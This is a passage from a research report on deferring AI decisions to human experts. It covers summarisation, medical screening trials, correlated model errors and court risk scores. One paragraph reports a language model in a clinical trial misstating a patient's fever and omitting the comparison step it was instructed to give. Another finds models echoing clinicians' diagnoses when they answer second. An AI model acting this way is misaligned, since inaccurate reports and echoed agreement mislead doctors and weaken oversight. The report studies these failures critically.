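| Token-level, trained rejector | Not tested | 7.6% (0.9) |

Token-level deferral clearly helped with the summaries. A perfect rejector would have achieved 15.5%, so the trained one got about half of the possible gain. One-time deferral helped with the routes, but its gain on the summaries was smaller than the variation between runs. Rayan and Tewari did not try token-level deferral on the routes because Gurobi takes about as long to choose one city as to complete the whole route.

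Each run used only 100 test examples, and ROUGE-1 doesn't measure whether a summary is true. For example, "The scan shows no cancer" and "the scan shows cancer" share nearly all their words. A hospital using partial deferral for medical reports would need a loss that penalises such errors heavily. It would also have trouble replacing the larger model with a doctor, who could reasonably be asked to finish a report but not to supply every fifth word.

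### When deferred cases have to wait

Setting a fixed price per call assumes that the expert is always available. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) study a language model that passes questions to human experts who can handle only a limited number at a time. Each deferred question joins a queue, so the penalty for deferring depends on the current length of the queue.

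They assign a cost to each wrong answer, each expert review and each round that a question spends waiting. The best policy is to defer a question when

(chance that the model is wrong) × (cost of an error) > (cost of a review) + (expected extra waiting cost)

The extra waiting cost includes delays to later questions. In the main experiments, an error cost 1, a review 0.25 and a round of waiting 0.03. With no waiting, the system should defer any answer that is less than 75% likely to be right. But the experts completed a review in only 35% of rounds. Even when the queue is empty and no more questions are coming, the expected waiting cost is 0.65 × 0.03 ÷ 0.35, or about 0.06, which lowers the threshold to 69%. The threshold falls further as the queue grows. If the model's answers to two patients are equally doubtful, the patient who asks at a busier time could therefore get the model's answer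 while the other gets an expert's.

The system also has to learn how accurate the model is, but it gets feedback on an answer only when an expert reviews it. Suppose answers with a certain confidence score are right 60% of the time, but the first three that experts review are all right. A system that relied on this 100% average would stop deferring such answers, so it would get no more reviews to correct the estimate. KL-PBD, the algorithm from Saketos and colleagues, instead uses an estimate near the bottom of the range that fits the evidence. It keeps deferring until it has enough reviews to justify relying on the model.

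They compared its total cost with that of an ideal policy that knows the model's accuracy from the start. They proved that the extra cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions, provided the model's accuracy at each confidence level isn't too close to a threshold. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of that number.

Saketos and colleagues then ran simulations with 100,000 questions drawn from two mathematics datasets and one of medical exam questions. A small language model answered each question 20 times, and the share of answers that agreed served as its confidence. On the medical questions, agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79% of the time and the other 68%. A policy that took the agreement rate at face value had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best version of KL-PBD. Agreement was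 more informative on the mathematics questions, and there the same policy was competitive with standard KL-PBD.

No experts took part in these simulations. The method assumes that experts are always right and that difficult questions take no longer to review than easy ones. An exact solver meets the first assumption, but a radiologist meets neither, and the experiments described earlier suggest that her accuracy may also depend on which cases she receives.

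### Whether a second machine justifies more confidence

Agreement between two models, which people often treat as a sign that the answer is right, is weaker evidence when the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose two models each err on 10% of yes-or-no cases. Both would be wrong on 1% of cases (10% of 10%) if their errors were independent, but on 10% if their errors coincided completely.

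| Relation between the errors | Both wrong | Models disagree | Models agree | Share of agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 180 | 820 | 1.2% |
| Half of each model's errors shared | 50 | 100 | 900 | 5.6% |
| Identical | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 10% |

In the first row, a hospital could accept the answers the models agree on and send the other 180 cases to a doctor. In the last row, the second model never flags a case, so paying for it achieves nothing.

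Independence is unlikely even if two teams build their models separately, because some cases are harder for everyone. Suppose each model errs on 5% of 800 easy cases and 30% of 200 hard ones, which is still 10% overall. Even if their errors are independent within each group, both models are wrong on about 2 easy cases and 18 hard ones, twice the 10 expected if their errors were independent overall. Ordinary software has the same problem. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written versions of a program each ran a million tests. The versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

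Language models also share many errors. Kim and colleagues took multiple-choice questions that two models both answered wrongly and counted how often they chose the same wrong option. Among 71 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Among 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that bought the two best models might therefore find their errors less independent than it expected.

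These percentages describe only cases where both models fail, not how often that happens, so a buyer can't put them directly into the table above. Random choice is also a weak baseline, since a plausible wrong option will attract any reader. But studies of voting show that shared errors have practical effects. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, so if they had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The majority was actually right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%.

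For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or from giving models authoritative sources, not from consensus. That is fair for simple voting, but a router that had learned which model to trust on each kind of question might correctly answer some of the questions that voting gets wrong. Stronger models tended to do better in every area of law, though, so the router would have less to learn.

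In radiology, Wind and colleagues tested four teams of three models. All three members gave the same wrong answer on 5.9% of questions on average, and on 6.5% when they had received the same reference material. Across the tests, voting was slightly less accurate on average than the best member.

Asking the same model again is even less informative than asking a different one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models estimated unknown quantities. The correlation between errors was 0.906 for two answers from the same model and 0.591 for answers from different models. The average of n answers whose errors have correlation ρ is as precise as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent answers. Thirty answers from one model are therefore as precise as about 1.1 independent answers, and one answer from each of 15 models as precise as about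 1.6. Removing questions with suspect answer keys changed little, so faulty questions were not the main cause of the correlation.

Shared errors can also cancel the benefit of a cascade. Suppose a small model makes 100 errors on 1,000 cases and a larger one makes 50. The small model defers 200 cases to the larger one, including 80 of its errors, and the other 20 errors remain. If the larger model's errors are spread evenly, it makes 10 on the deferred cases, and the system makes 30 in total. If the same cases are hard for both models, the larger one might make 40 of its 50 errors on the deferred cases. The system then makes 60 errors, more than the 50 the larger model would make alone.

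Choosing dissimilar models may reduce the overlap in their errors. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how well their responses to open-ended prompts compressed together, since texts with common patterns take up less space as a pair. They then measured shared wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, using a scale on which 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 and the most different averaged 0.086, which is still above chance. The study didn't test whether pairing dissimilar models makes a team more accurate.

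### What a second machine can't supply in a hospital or court

Some language models are poor at finding errors in clinical notes, but Amoei and colleagues report that health systems often introduce models on the assumption that another automated check can only reduce error. *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection* (2026) tested 15 models on pairs of clinical notes, one with an error and one without. Models often gave the same verdict on both notes, even when they had located the relevant passage. A model that flags every note catches every error but doesn't help the doctor decide which notes to worry about.

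A doctor is probably a more independent check on a model than a second model is. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025), cited by Amoei and colleagues, compared physicians and language models on 2,133 written cases and found that the errors of physicians and models differed more than those of two models. But this independence is easy to lose. In a later analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial, a model repeated every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, but in only 3% when it answered first. A cascade could have a similar problem if it shows the larger model the small model's answer, so sending only the original question is safer.

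Amoei and colleagues want hospitals to measure how often a clinician and a model fail on the same cases before adopting the model. The same audit would work for two models, but it needs a lot of data. In their example, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%, so if their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.71%. They suggest rejecting the model if the actual rate is more than 1.2 times as high. Even if the errors were independent, an audit of 1,000 cases would show this convincingly only 3% of the time, and one of 20,000 cases 60% of the time. In a court, selective labels would make the audit harder still.

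A second model also usually works from the same file as the first. If a nurse recorded the wrong dose or a police report left out a witness, both models receive the same faulty account. A doctor can examine the patient again and a judge can question the witness, but a model can only recommend that someone take these steps. A second model cannot serve as the human overseer that European law requires for high-risk systems, or be held accountable to the patient or defendant for a mistake.

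A hospital could still place a larger model between the small model and the doctor. Out of 1,000 cases, the small model might decide 700 and the larger one 250, leaving 50 for the doctor. This would save much of her time, but those 50 would be the cases neither model could settle, so her accuracy on them might be well below her average.

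## Deferral and case routing in healthcare

Most of the experts in the experiments so far were simulations or online volunteers. In healthcare, researchers have also tested case routing on real patients' records and, for breast cancer screening, in live programmes with hundreds of thousands of women. The live studies are the most direct evidence on premise 3 of the argument for trust, that the gain in accuracy holds in real use. In the largest of them, though, a radiologist still read every image.

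### CoDoC and its score ranges

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow) is a rejector for hospitals that have bought a diagnostic program and can't retrain it. In *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) trained it on the program's score, the clinician's opinion and the true outcome, such as a biopsy result, for each past case. In use, CoDoC receives only the score. It has no access to the image or the patient's record, so it can learn only which ranges of scores to defer.

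The diagnostic program flags every patient who scores above a cut-off. Below the cut-off it would clear the patient, so deferring changes the result only if the clinician would have flagged her. That raises sensitivity if she is ill and lowers specificity if she is healthy. Above the cut-off, deferring changes the result only if the clinician would have cleared her, which raises specificity if she is healthy and lowers sensitivity if she is ill. The designer chooses a weight λ between 0 and 1 for sensitivity, which leaves 1 − λ for specificity. The advantage of deferring at a given score is then

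below the cut-off: λ × I(flagged) − (1 − λ) × H(flagged)

above the cut-off: (1 − λ) × H(cleared) − λ × I(cleared)

I(flagged) is the share of all ill patients who have that score and were flagged by the clinician, and H(flagged) is the corresponding share of all healthy patients. I(cleared) and H(cleared) are the same shares, but with patients the clinician cleared. CoDoC defers at every score where the advantage is positive.

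Suppose a hospital has records of 100 women with cancer and 10,000 without, and gives sensitivity and specificity equal weight.

| Program's score | Program's answer | Women on whom the clinician disagreed | Effect of deferring, in percentage points | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | 1 with cancer, 200 without | Sensitivity +1, specificity −2 | Program |
| Just below the cut-off | Clear | 4 with cancer, 150 without | Sensitivity +4, specificity −1.5 | Clinician |
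| Just above the cut-off | Flag | 2 with cancer, 600 without | Sensitivity −2, specificity +6 | Clinician |
| High | Flag | 3 with cancer, 50 without | Sensitivity −3, specificity +0.5 | Program |

The number of cancers in this table is realistically small, which makes the boundaries hard to place. Leibig and colleagues chose their two cut-offs by trying different pairs on past exams, but when those exams include few cancers, many pairs do equally well. CoDoC instead counts each past case as evidence about neighbouring scores too, which smooths the estimates and produces a single boundary. The two methods gave nearly identical results with plenty of past cases, but CoDoC did better on new exams when there were fewer than 1,000 past cases.

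Dvijotham and colleagues tested CoDoC on mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Doctors confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each exam, and a third may settle disagreements.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Program alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First radiologist alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
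| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading, set for fewer false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading, set for more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

These sensitivities count cancers that nobody noticed at screening, so they are lower than the ones Leibig and colleagues reported. Dvijotham and colleagues report 25% fewer false positives than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers. They also report 66% less work for clinicians, who would read each exam 0.7 times on average instead of 2.1. The specificities in the table imply a somewhat smaller drop in false positives, from 39 to 31 per 1,000 healthy women, or about 20%.

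The version that defers to one radiologist needs only 0.15 readings per exam. Dvijotham and colleagues call it more accurate than double reading, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower, or about 13 more missed cancers out of 414. In their statistical test, they allowed a loss of up to 5 points before counting sensitivity as worse, and a screening programme might set a stricter limit.

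Although CoDoC relied on the score alone and received no information about age, it deferred more exams of women over 70, for whom the program was much less specific than the radiologist. This recovered much of the lost specificity, but the system still did no better than the radiologist in that group.

CoDoC gave mixed results for tuberculosis. At three screening centres in Dhaka, 23,954 people had both a chest X-ray and a laboratory test of their sputum. The task was to decide from the X-ray who needed the laboratory test. Dvijotham and colleagues combined CoDoC with each of five commercial programs, all of which were more accurate than the radiologists. For three programs, CoDoC deferred about a quarter to a third of the X-rays to a radiologist and reduced false positives by 5% to 15% without a meaningful loss of sensitivity. For the two most accurate programs, deferral brought no benefit.

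Dvijotham and colleagues then checked whether a better rule could have helped those two programs. They allowed up to ten separate ranges of scores and let the system learn from the same cases they would test it on, which amounts to giving it the answers in advance. Even so, it barely improved on the program alone. Hospitals may find it useful to run this check on their own records before paying for a deferring system, because it can show that premise 1 is unlikely to hold. However, the check covers only rules based on the program's score. A rejector that also used the patient's history might still identify cases where the radiologist is better.

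All these results come from stored cases, so they assume that clinicians would read a queue of deferred exams as accurately as before. No trial of CoDoC with live patients appears to have followed. The closest later work, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, includes a trial run of a Google mammography program at 12 sites in the UK's National Health Service. The program scored 9,266 exams without affecting anyone's care. Its scores had shifted from those in the earlier data, and the researchers had to recalibrate its cut-off. A similar shift would also put CoDoC's deferral ranges in the wrong place. But the study considered the program as a substitute for the second radiologist, not as part of a system that defers cases.

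Other recent deferral systems are no closer to clinical use. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for judging liver scarring that reduced the number of scans radiologists had to assess by 73.7% to 92.0% on its test sets. *Causal Uncertainty-Decomposed Ensemble Learning for Confounding-Aware Skin Cancer Detection in Dermoscopic Images* reports that deferral reduced missed cancers among the cases the model decided itself, but states that its thresholds are not suitable for clinical use.

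### Decision referral in live screening

Leibig and colleagues call their design "decision referral." Moving its two cut-offs changes how many exams the program clears and how readily it flags others. In one configuration, the program correctly cleared 73.8% of exams at the outside sites, with about the same sensitivity as a single radiologist and a specificity 2.5 points higher. In another, it cleared only 44.5% and flagged exams more readily, which raised sensitivity by 6 points but lowered specificity by 2.4.

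These comparisons were with one radiologist, but the German screening programme has two read every exam. The archive contained only cancers found at screening, so any cancer that the first reader missed and the software caught had already been caught by the second reader. The simulation therefore couldn't show whether the software would help where two radiologists already read every exam.

The PRAIM study analysed the exams of 461,818 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023 (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each exam independently. If either found it suspicious, a conference of radiologists decided whether to recall the woman for further tests.

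A later version of the program scored every exam, but radiologists saw the results only if they used the program's own viewing software. The program tagged about 57% of exams as "normal". For the most suspicious 1.5%, it acted as a safety net, showing an alert only if the radiologist had first read the exam unaided and judged it unsuspicious. She could then change her assessment or reject the alert. Eisemann and colleagues counted an exam as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the viewing software to submit a report.

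In PRAIM, a radiologist read every exam and could overrule the program, so the study tested advice rather than deferral. It does show how the program's confident judgements performed in a working clinic, which could not be learned from the archive.

Eisemann and colleagues let radiologists choose for each exam whether to use the software, which made exams read with and without it much harder to compare. Radiologists could see the "normal" tags in the list of waiting exams before they chose. Some read the tagged exams with the new software and switched to their usual viewer for the others, partly because the usual viewer had better tools for examining suspicious areas. The AI-supported group therefore included more than its share of healthy women. Some radiologists also used the software much more than others, so the groups differed in who read the exams.

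To correct for this, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each exam was to be in the AI-supported group, given who read it and whether it had a "normal" tag. They then gave the most weight to exams that were about equally likely to be in either group.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, uncorrected | 6.4 | 6.0 |
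| Cancers found per 1,000 women, corrected | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, uncorrected | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, corrected | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After correction, cancer detection was 17.6% higher with AI support (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were 2.5% lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Without the correction, the AI-supported group had 16% more recalls, so the claim that AI found more cancers without extra recalls depends heavily on the statistical model.

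Two findings support the correction. Other methods gave similar results, and when Eisemann and colleagues repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, the difference in detection fell to 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). But weighting can balance only the factors it includes, so it would not account for a radiologist opening an untagged exam, finding it difficult and moving it to the other viewer. Vara, which makes the program, also employed some of the study's authors.

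How much women gained from the extra detection is also uncertain. Of the one additional cancer found per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these growths would never cause harm, and treating those exposes women to unnecessary surgery. The rise in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant.

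### MASAI

The Swedish MASAI trial avoided PRAIM's selection problem by assigning women to groups at random. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported its final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women either to standard double reading or to screening in which an AI program scored each exam's risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read exams scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas on the images.

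The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening round, or within two years if no further round is due. These cancers include tumours that the readers missed and others that grew quickly after the exam. Neither Leibig and colleagues' archive nor the PRAIM results included them.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
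|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the underlying counts, 82 and 93 interval cancers, and the 44% reduction in reading workload mentioned earlier.

Gommers and colleagues designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. Because 18% is within the margin, the trial showed non-inferiority. To show a reduction, the whole interval would have to lie below zero. If the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 41% of the time. AusDoc's title therefore presents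 a difference that may be due to chance as a finding. With event rates like these, a trial would need to be about five times as large for a 12% reduction to be statistically significant.

The increase in sensitivity, by contrast, was significant (p = 0.031). Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so the published figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. Most of the improvement comes from these extra detections, since the AI group's sensitivity would still have been 78% if it had also had 93 interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers may have been harmless, as in PRAIM, but in MASAI sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for in-situ ones, so overdiagnosis is less likely to explain the whole gain. Following the same women through later screening rounds would help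 settle this.

In MASAI, the AI program determined how much attention each exam received, but a radiologist still read every image and people made every diagnosis. Gommers says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI.

The trial provides strong evidence that a working screening programme can use a program's risk score to allocate radiologists' time without making results worse. It provides weaker evidence for premise 1 of the argument about deferral, because the score estimated the woman's risk, not whether a second radiologist would do better than the first. The trial also can't separate the effect of routing from the effect of the marks on the images. Reading most exams once instead of twice can't by itself reveal more cancers, so the marks,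 which are a form of advice, probably account for much of the higher sensitivity.

### Leaving normal scans unread

Delegation goes further by letting the system clear exams without a reader. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened in PRAIM if nobody had read the exams tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 56.7% less reading to do, and recalls would have been 15.0% lower than with standard reading. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher, because only 20 of the 1,679 cancers that radiologists found in the AI-supported group were in exams tagged "normal".

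Leaving the tagged exams unread would have missed the cancers in those 20 women. There may be others, since a cancer that the program and both radiologists missed would appear only in later follow-up. The tags may also have influenced the radiologists. In the AI-supported group, they found 20 cancers in 154,891 tagged exams, or 1.3 per 10,000. In the standard group, where readers submitted their reports without the AI software, they found 25 in 107,164, or 2.3 per 10,000. The numbers are small and nobody assigned these exams at random, but a gap in this direction would be expected if a "normal" tag made radiologists less watchful. When radiologists could see the tags, they spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged exams and 30 seconds on unclassified ones.

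If the tag did have this effect, a radiologist's glance at every cleared exam gives less protection than it appears to. A clinic would learn more by sending her a sample of cleared exams without the tag, as in the blind audits described earlier.

A Spanish trial led by Esperanza Elías-Cabot tested this step prospectively. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) reports on 31,301 women who had routine screening between March 2022 and January 2024. In the AI strategy, exams that the program classified as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. Every exam also went through standard double reading, so no woman's result depended on the program alone.

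The AI strategy reduced radiologists' workload by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, an increase of 15.2% (interval 6.6% to 24.4%). But recalls also rose by 14.8%, more than the researchers had agreed to accept. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, reports that the recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5% but mistakenly describes the result as non-inferior. For every 1,000 women screened, this means seven more recalls and one more cancer found. The increases came from ordinary digital mammography. Detection and recall rates remained stable with tomosynthesis, which builds a layered image of the breast.

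This trial is the most direct evidence here on delegation in breast screening, but it combines two changes. The program cleared some exams alone and advised radiologists on the rest. The higher detection must come from the exams that people read, since an unread exam can't lead to a diagnosis. The trial therefore supports the combination more than the safety of leaving exams unread, for which interval cancers are the important test. The parallel design makes that test difficult, because a cancer that standard reading catches can't become an interval cancer.

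IDx-DR, which checks for diabetic eye disease using photographs of the retina taken in ordinary doctors' offices, was the first diagnostic AI that US regulators authorised to work without a clinician's interpretation. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises its trial, in which it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% among 900 patients. It could grade the images of 96.1% of patients, so a clinic has to make other arrangements for the rest. This is a limited form of abstention because it depends on image quality and not on a comparison with an eye specialist.

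At that sensitivity, the program would miss 128 of every 1,000 patients with the disease. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on what would happen otherwise. A patient who would otherwise get no eye exam benefits from a test that catches most cases, but a woman whose mammogram would otherwise be read by two radiologists could be worse off if neither reads it. Evidence from eye screening therefore can't show whether replacing both radiologists is acceptable in mammography.

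*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review of work published between 2015 and 2025, concludes that the evidence supports AI as a second reader but not as an autonomous replacement for the radiologist. Across studies, AI working alone had an average area under the ROC curve of about 0.89, but the likely range in a new setting was 0.73 to 0.96. A value of 0.96 would be excellent, but 0.73 would be unacceptable for clearing exams without a radiologist reading them, so a hospital can't rely on the average when it sets its own cut-offs.

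Yesil (2026), in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*, reports that the next large trial, of 700,000 women at 30 British sites, is examining whether software can replace the second radiologist. The first radiologist would still read every mammogram, so this trial will not test unread exams either. It could be large enough to detect a difference in interval cancers of the size seen in MASAI, though it tests a different arrangement of readers.

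### Language models and clinicians

Trials of language models in medicine have mostly examined advice. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases based on real patients and asked them to list possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and propose next steps. The doctors worked with a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to analyse the case independently, compare its conclusions with the doctor's and comment on any differences.

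One group saw the model's analysis before forming their own. The other answered first, using only conventional resources such as medical reference sites, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers. Two physicians graded the responses without knowing who had produced them.

| Who answered | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with conventional resources | 75% |
| Doctors who answered before seeing the model's analysis, after revision | 82% |
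| Doctors who saw the model's analysis first | 85% |
| Model alone | 87% |

Both ways of working with the model improved on conventional resources. The difference between the two was not significant overall, but doctors who saw the model's analysis first did better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The 75% baseline comes from the second group's original answers, and no group reconsidered its answers without AI, so the second group's improvement may partly reflect the chance to look at the case again.

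Everett and colleagues built on an earlier trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues. In that trial, doctors who used an ordinary version of the model on the same cases did not do significantly better than doctors without it, and they did worse than the model alone. Everett and colleagues attribute their better results to their design, since the model alone scored about as well in both trials. But only 8% of their participants had never used generative AI before, compared with 32% in the earlier trial, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

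None of this shows whether deferral would work, because a doctor decided every case after seeing the model's output. Everett and colleagues did not test whether a rejector could identify the cases on which doctors do better than the model.

The written cases also leave out much of what a doctor might contribute, because they already contain the patient's history, examination and test results. In a clinic, someone has to decide what to ask and which tests to order. A language model that performs well on a finished summary may do worse when it has to collect the facts itself. Everett and colleagues describe their results as a source of hypotheses rather than as proof of clinical benefit.

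The model in this trial often repeated the doctor's diagnoses when it answered second, so its agreement is less informative. It also included all her recommended next steps in 52% of those cases, compared with 24% when it answered first.

### What clinicians and patients thought

Everett and colleagues surveyed doctors before and after the session. The share open to using AI for complex clinical reasoning rose from 91% to 99%. Nearly all enjoyed working with the model, and about 96% in each group said its recommendations made them more confident in their list of possible diagnoses.

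Their performance improved less consistently than their confidence. When doctors first answered a case alone and then saw the model's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases, fell in 8% and stayed the same in the rest. The survey and the scores measure different things, so they can't show that any particular doctor was overconfident. But premise 4 requires people to rely on a model according to how reliable it is, and an almost universal increase in confidence is poor evidence of that. The participants had also volunteered for a study of AI, and most already used it.

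The model's behavior gave some reasons for caution. In 10% of the cases where it answered second, it did not show the comparison of the two analyses, which the design depended on. In one conversation it said that a patient had a fever when his temperature was slightly below the usual threshold, and it corrected itself only after the doctor objected.

In PRAIM, radiologists saw 2,233 safety-net alerts and changed their assessment in response to 1,077 of them (48%). Doctors later diagnosed cancer in 204 of these 1,077 cases. Nobody yet knows whether the radiologists were right to dismiss the other alerts, because some of those women may turn out to have had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues plan to examine this after two to three years of follow-up.

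The screening studies provide little evidence about patients' trust. PRAIM sites told women that they used AI, but the women did not know which group their exam would fall into, and the study's outcomes did not include their opinions. According to Lund University, women in MASAI noticed no difference in the exam. Women's participation in these studies therefore doesn't show that they trusted the AI, much less that they would accept a result that no radiologist had checked. The researchers who reported the Spanish trial ask others to consider how relying on AI for the first reading would affect trust in screening.

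The closest evidence from a system that works without a clinician comes from ACCESS, a randomised trial cited in *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. In the trial, an autonomous AI eye exam raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. These patients were willing to take the test, but they may have valued its convenience more than they trusted its answer.

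## Advice and deferral in criminal justice

Courts also sort people by risk, but they use the results almost entirely as advice. In the United States, risk scores appear at three main points in a criminal case. At a bail hearing soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the arrestee until trial and on what conditions. At sentencing, a judge chooses a punishment for someone found guilty. Later, a parole board may consider releasing a prisoner early.

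The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used bail score, uses a person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. It rates the risks of missing a court date and of committing a new crime from 1 to 6, and adds a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. A fixed formula combines these ratings with local considerations, such as the court's resources, and recommends either cash bail or release on a signed promise to return. COMPAS, a commercial score, can appear in the report that a judge reads before sentencing. It uses the criminal file and an interview to rate a defendant from 1 to 10 on three kinds of risk.

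Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed research on these tools and found that most rely on older statistical methods rather than machine learning. The only machine-learning tool they could find in use was at Pennsylvania's parole board. The tools are moderately accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review in which the area under the ROC curve for bail scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

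Dyevre and Shahvaroughi state that a human makes the final decision with or without a score. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) also wrote in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that human judges made all such decisions in the United States. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review describes no court that uses true deferral, in which a machine decides some cases alone, but it excluded research on fully automated adjudication, so it can't show that no such court exists.

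*Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (Manchanda, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in Harris County, Texas, that resembles deferral. Staff screen some arrestees in advance, and those they find eligible can be released without a bail hearing. This saves hearing time on easy cases, but people do the screening and a magistrate must approve each release.

### The legal limits in Loomis

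Courts treat scores as advice partly because of the law. The best-known ruling is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report in which COMPAS rated Loomis high risk on all three scales. The report also warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison. When he ruled out probation, the judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under earlier supervision.

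Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the formula was secret, and his score was based on data about groups and took gender into account. The court rejected these arguments but restricted how judges may use the score. It can be one relevant factor, for example in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision, but it can't be "determinative". According to *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, published by Today's General Counsel, judges also can't use it to justify a longer or shorter sentence.

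The court requires any report containing a COMPAS score to give the judge four warnings:

- The company has kept secret how it weighs the factors.
- Nobody had yet validated the score on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

COMPAS compares a defendant with a group of similar people. A young, unemployed man with an early first arrest and a history of failing supervision can therefore score medium or high for violence without having committed a violent offence. The court in *Loomis* expects judges to notice such cases, and it cites guidance from Wisconsin's corrections department that staff will disagree with the score in about 10% of cases. If a machine sentenced some defendants alone, its output would determine their sentences,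 which the court's reasoning appears to rule out. But the decision binds only Wisconsin's courts, and Loomis challenged the score only at sentencing, not in decisions such as bail.

The rule against determinative use is hard to enforce. The trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Nobody can verify this, and if it is true, the score contributed very little. The warnings give judges reasons to be cautious but no way to determine how much weight a score deserves. Abrahamson's concurrence in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* calls for judges to explain their reasoning about the score on the record, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine.

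Deferral faces obstacles besides the law. Imai and colleagues mention the wish to preserve human agency and accountability, and the European oversight duties described earlier reflect the same concern. Sentencing also serves purposes that a risk score doesn't address, such as punishment in proportion to the crime. Bail is closer to a pure prediction problem because the judge mainly considers whether the arrestee will return to court and not commit a crime before then. Bail is therefore the best place to test whether an algorithm could safely take over some cases.

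### Outcomes that nobody observes

Any such test has to deal with selective labels, since nobody finds out what a detained arrestee would have done if released.

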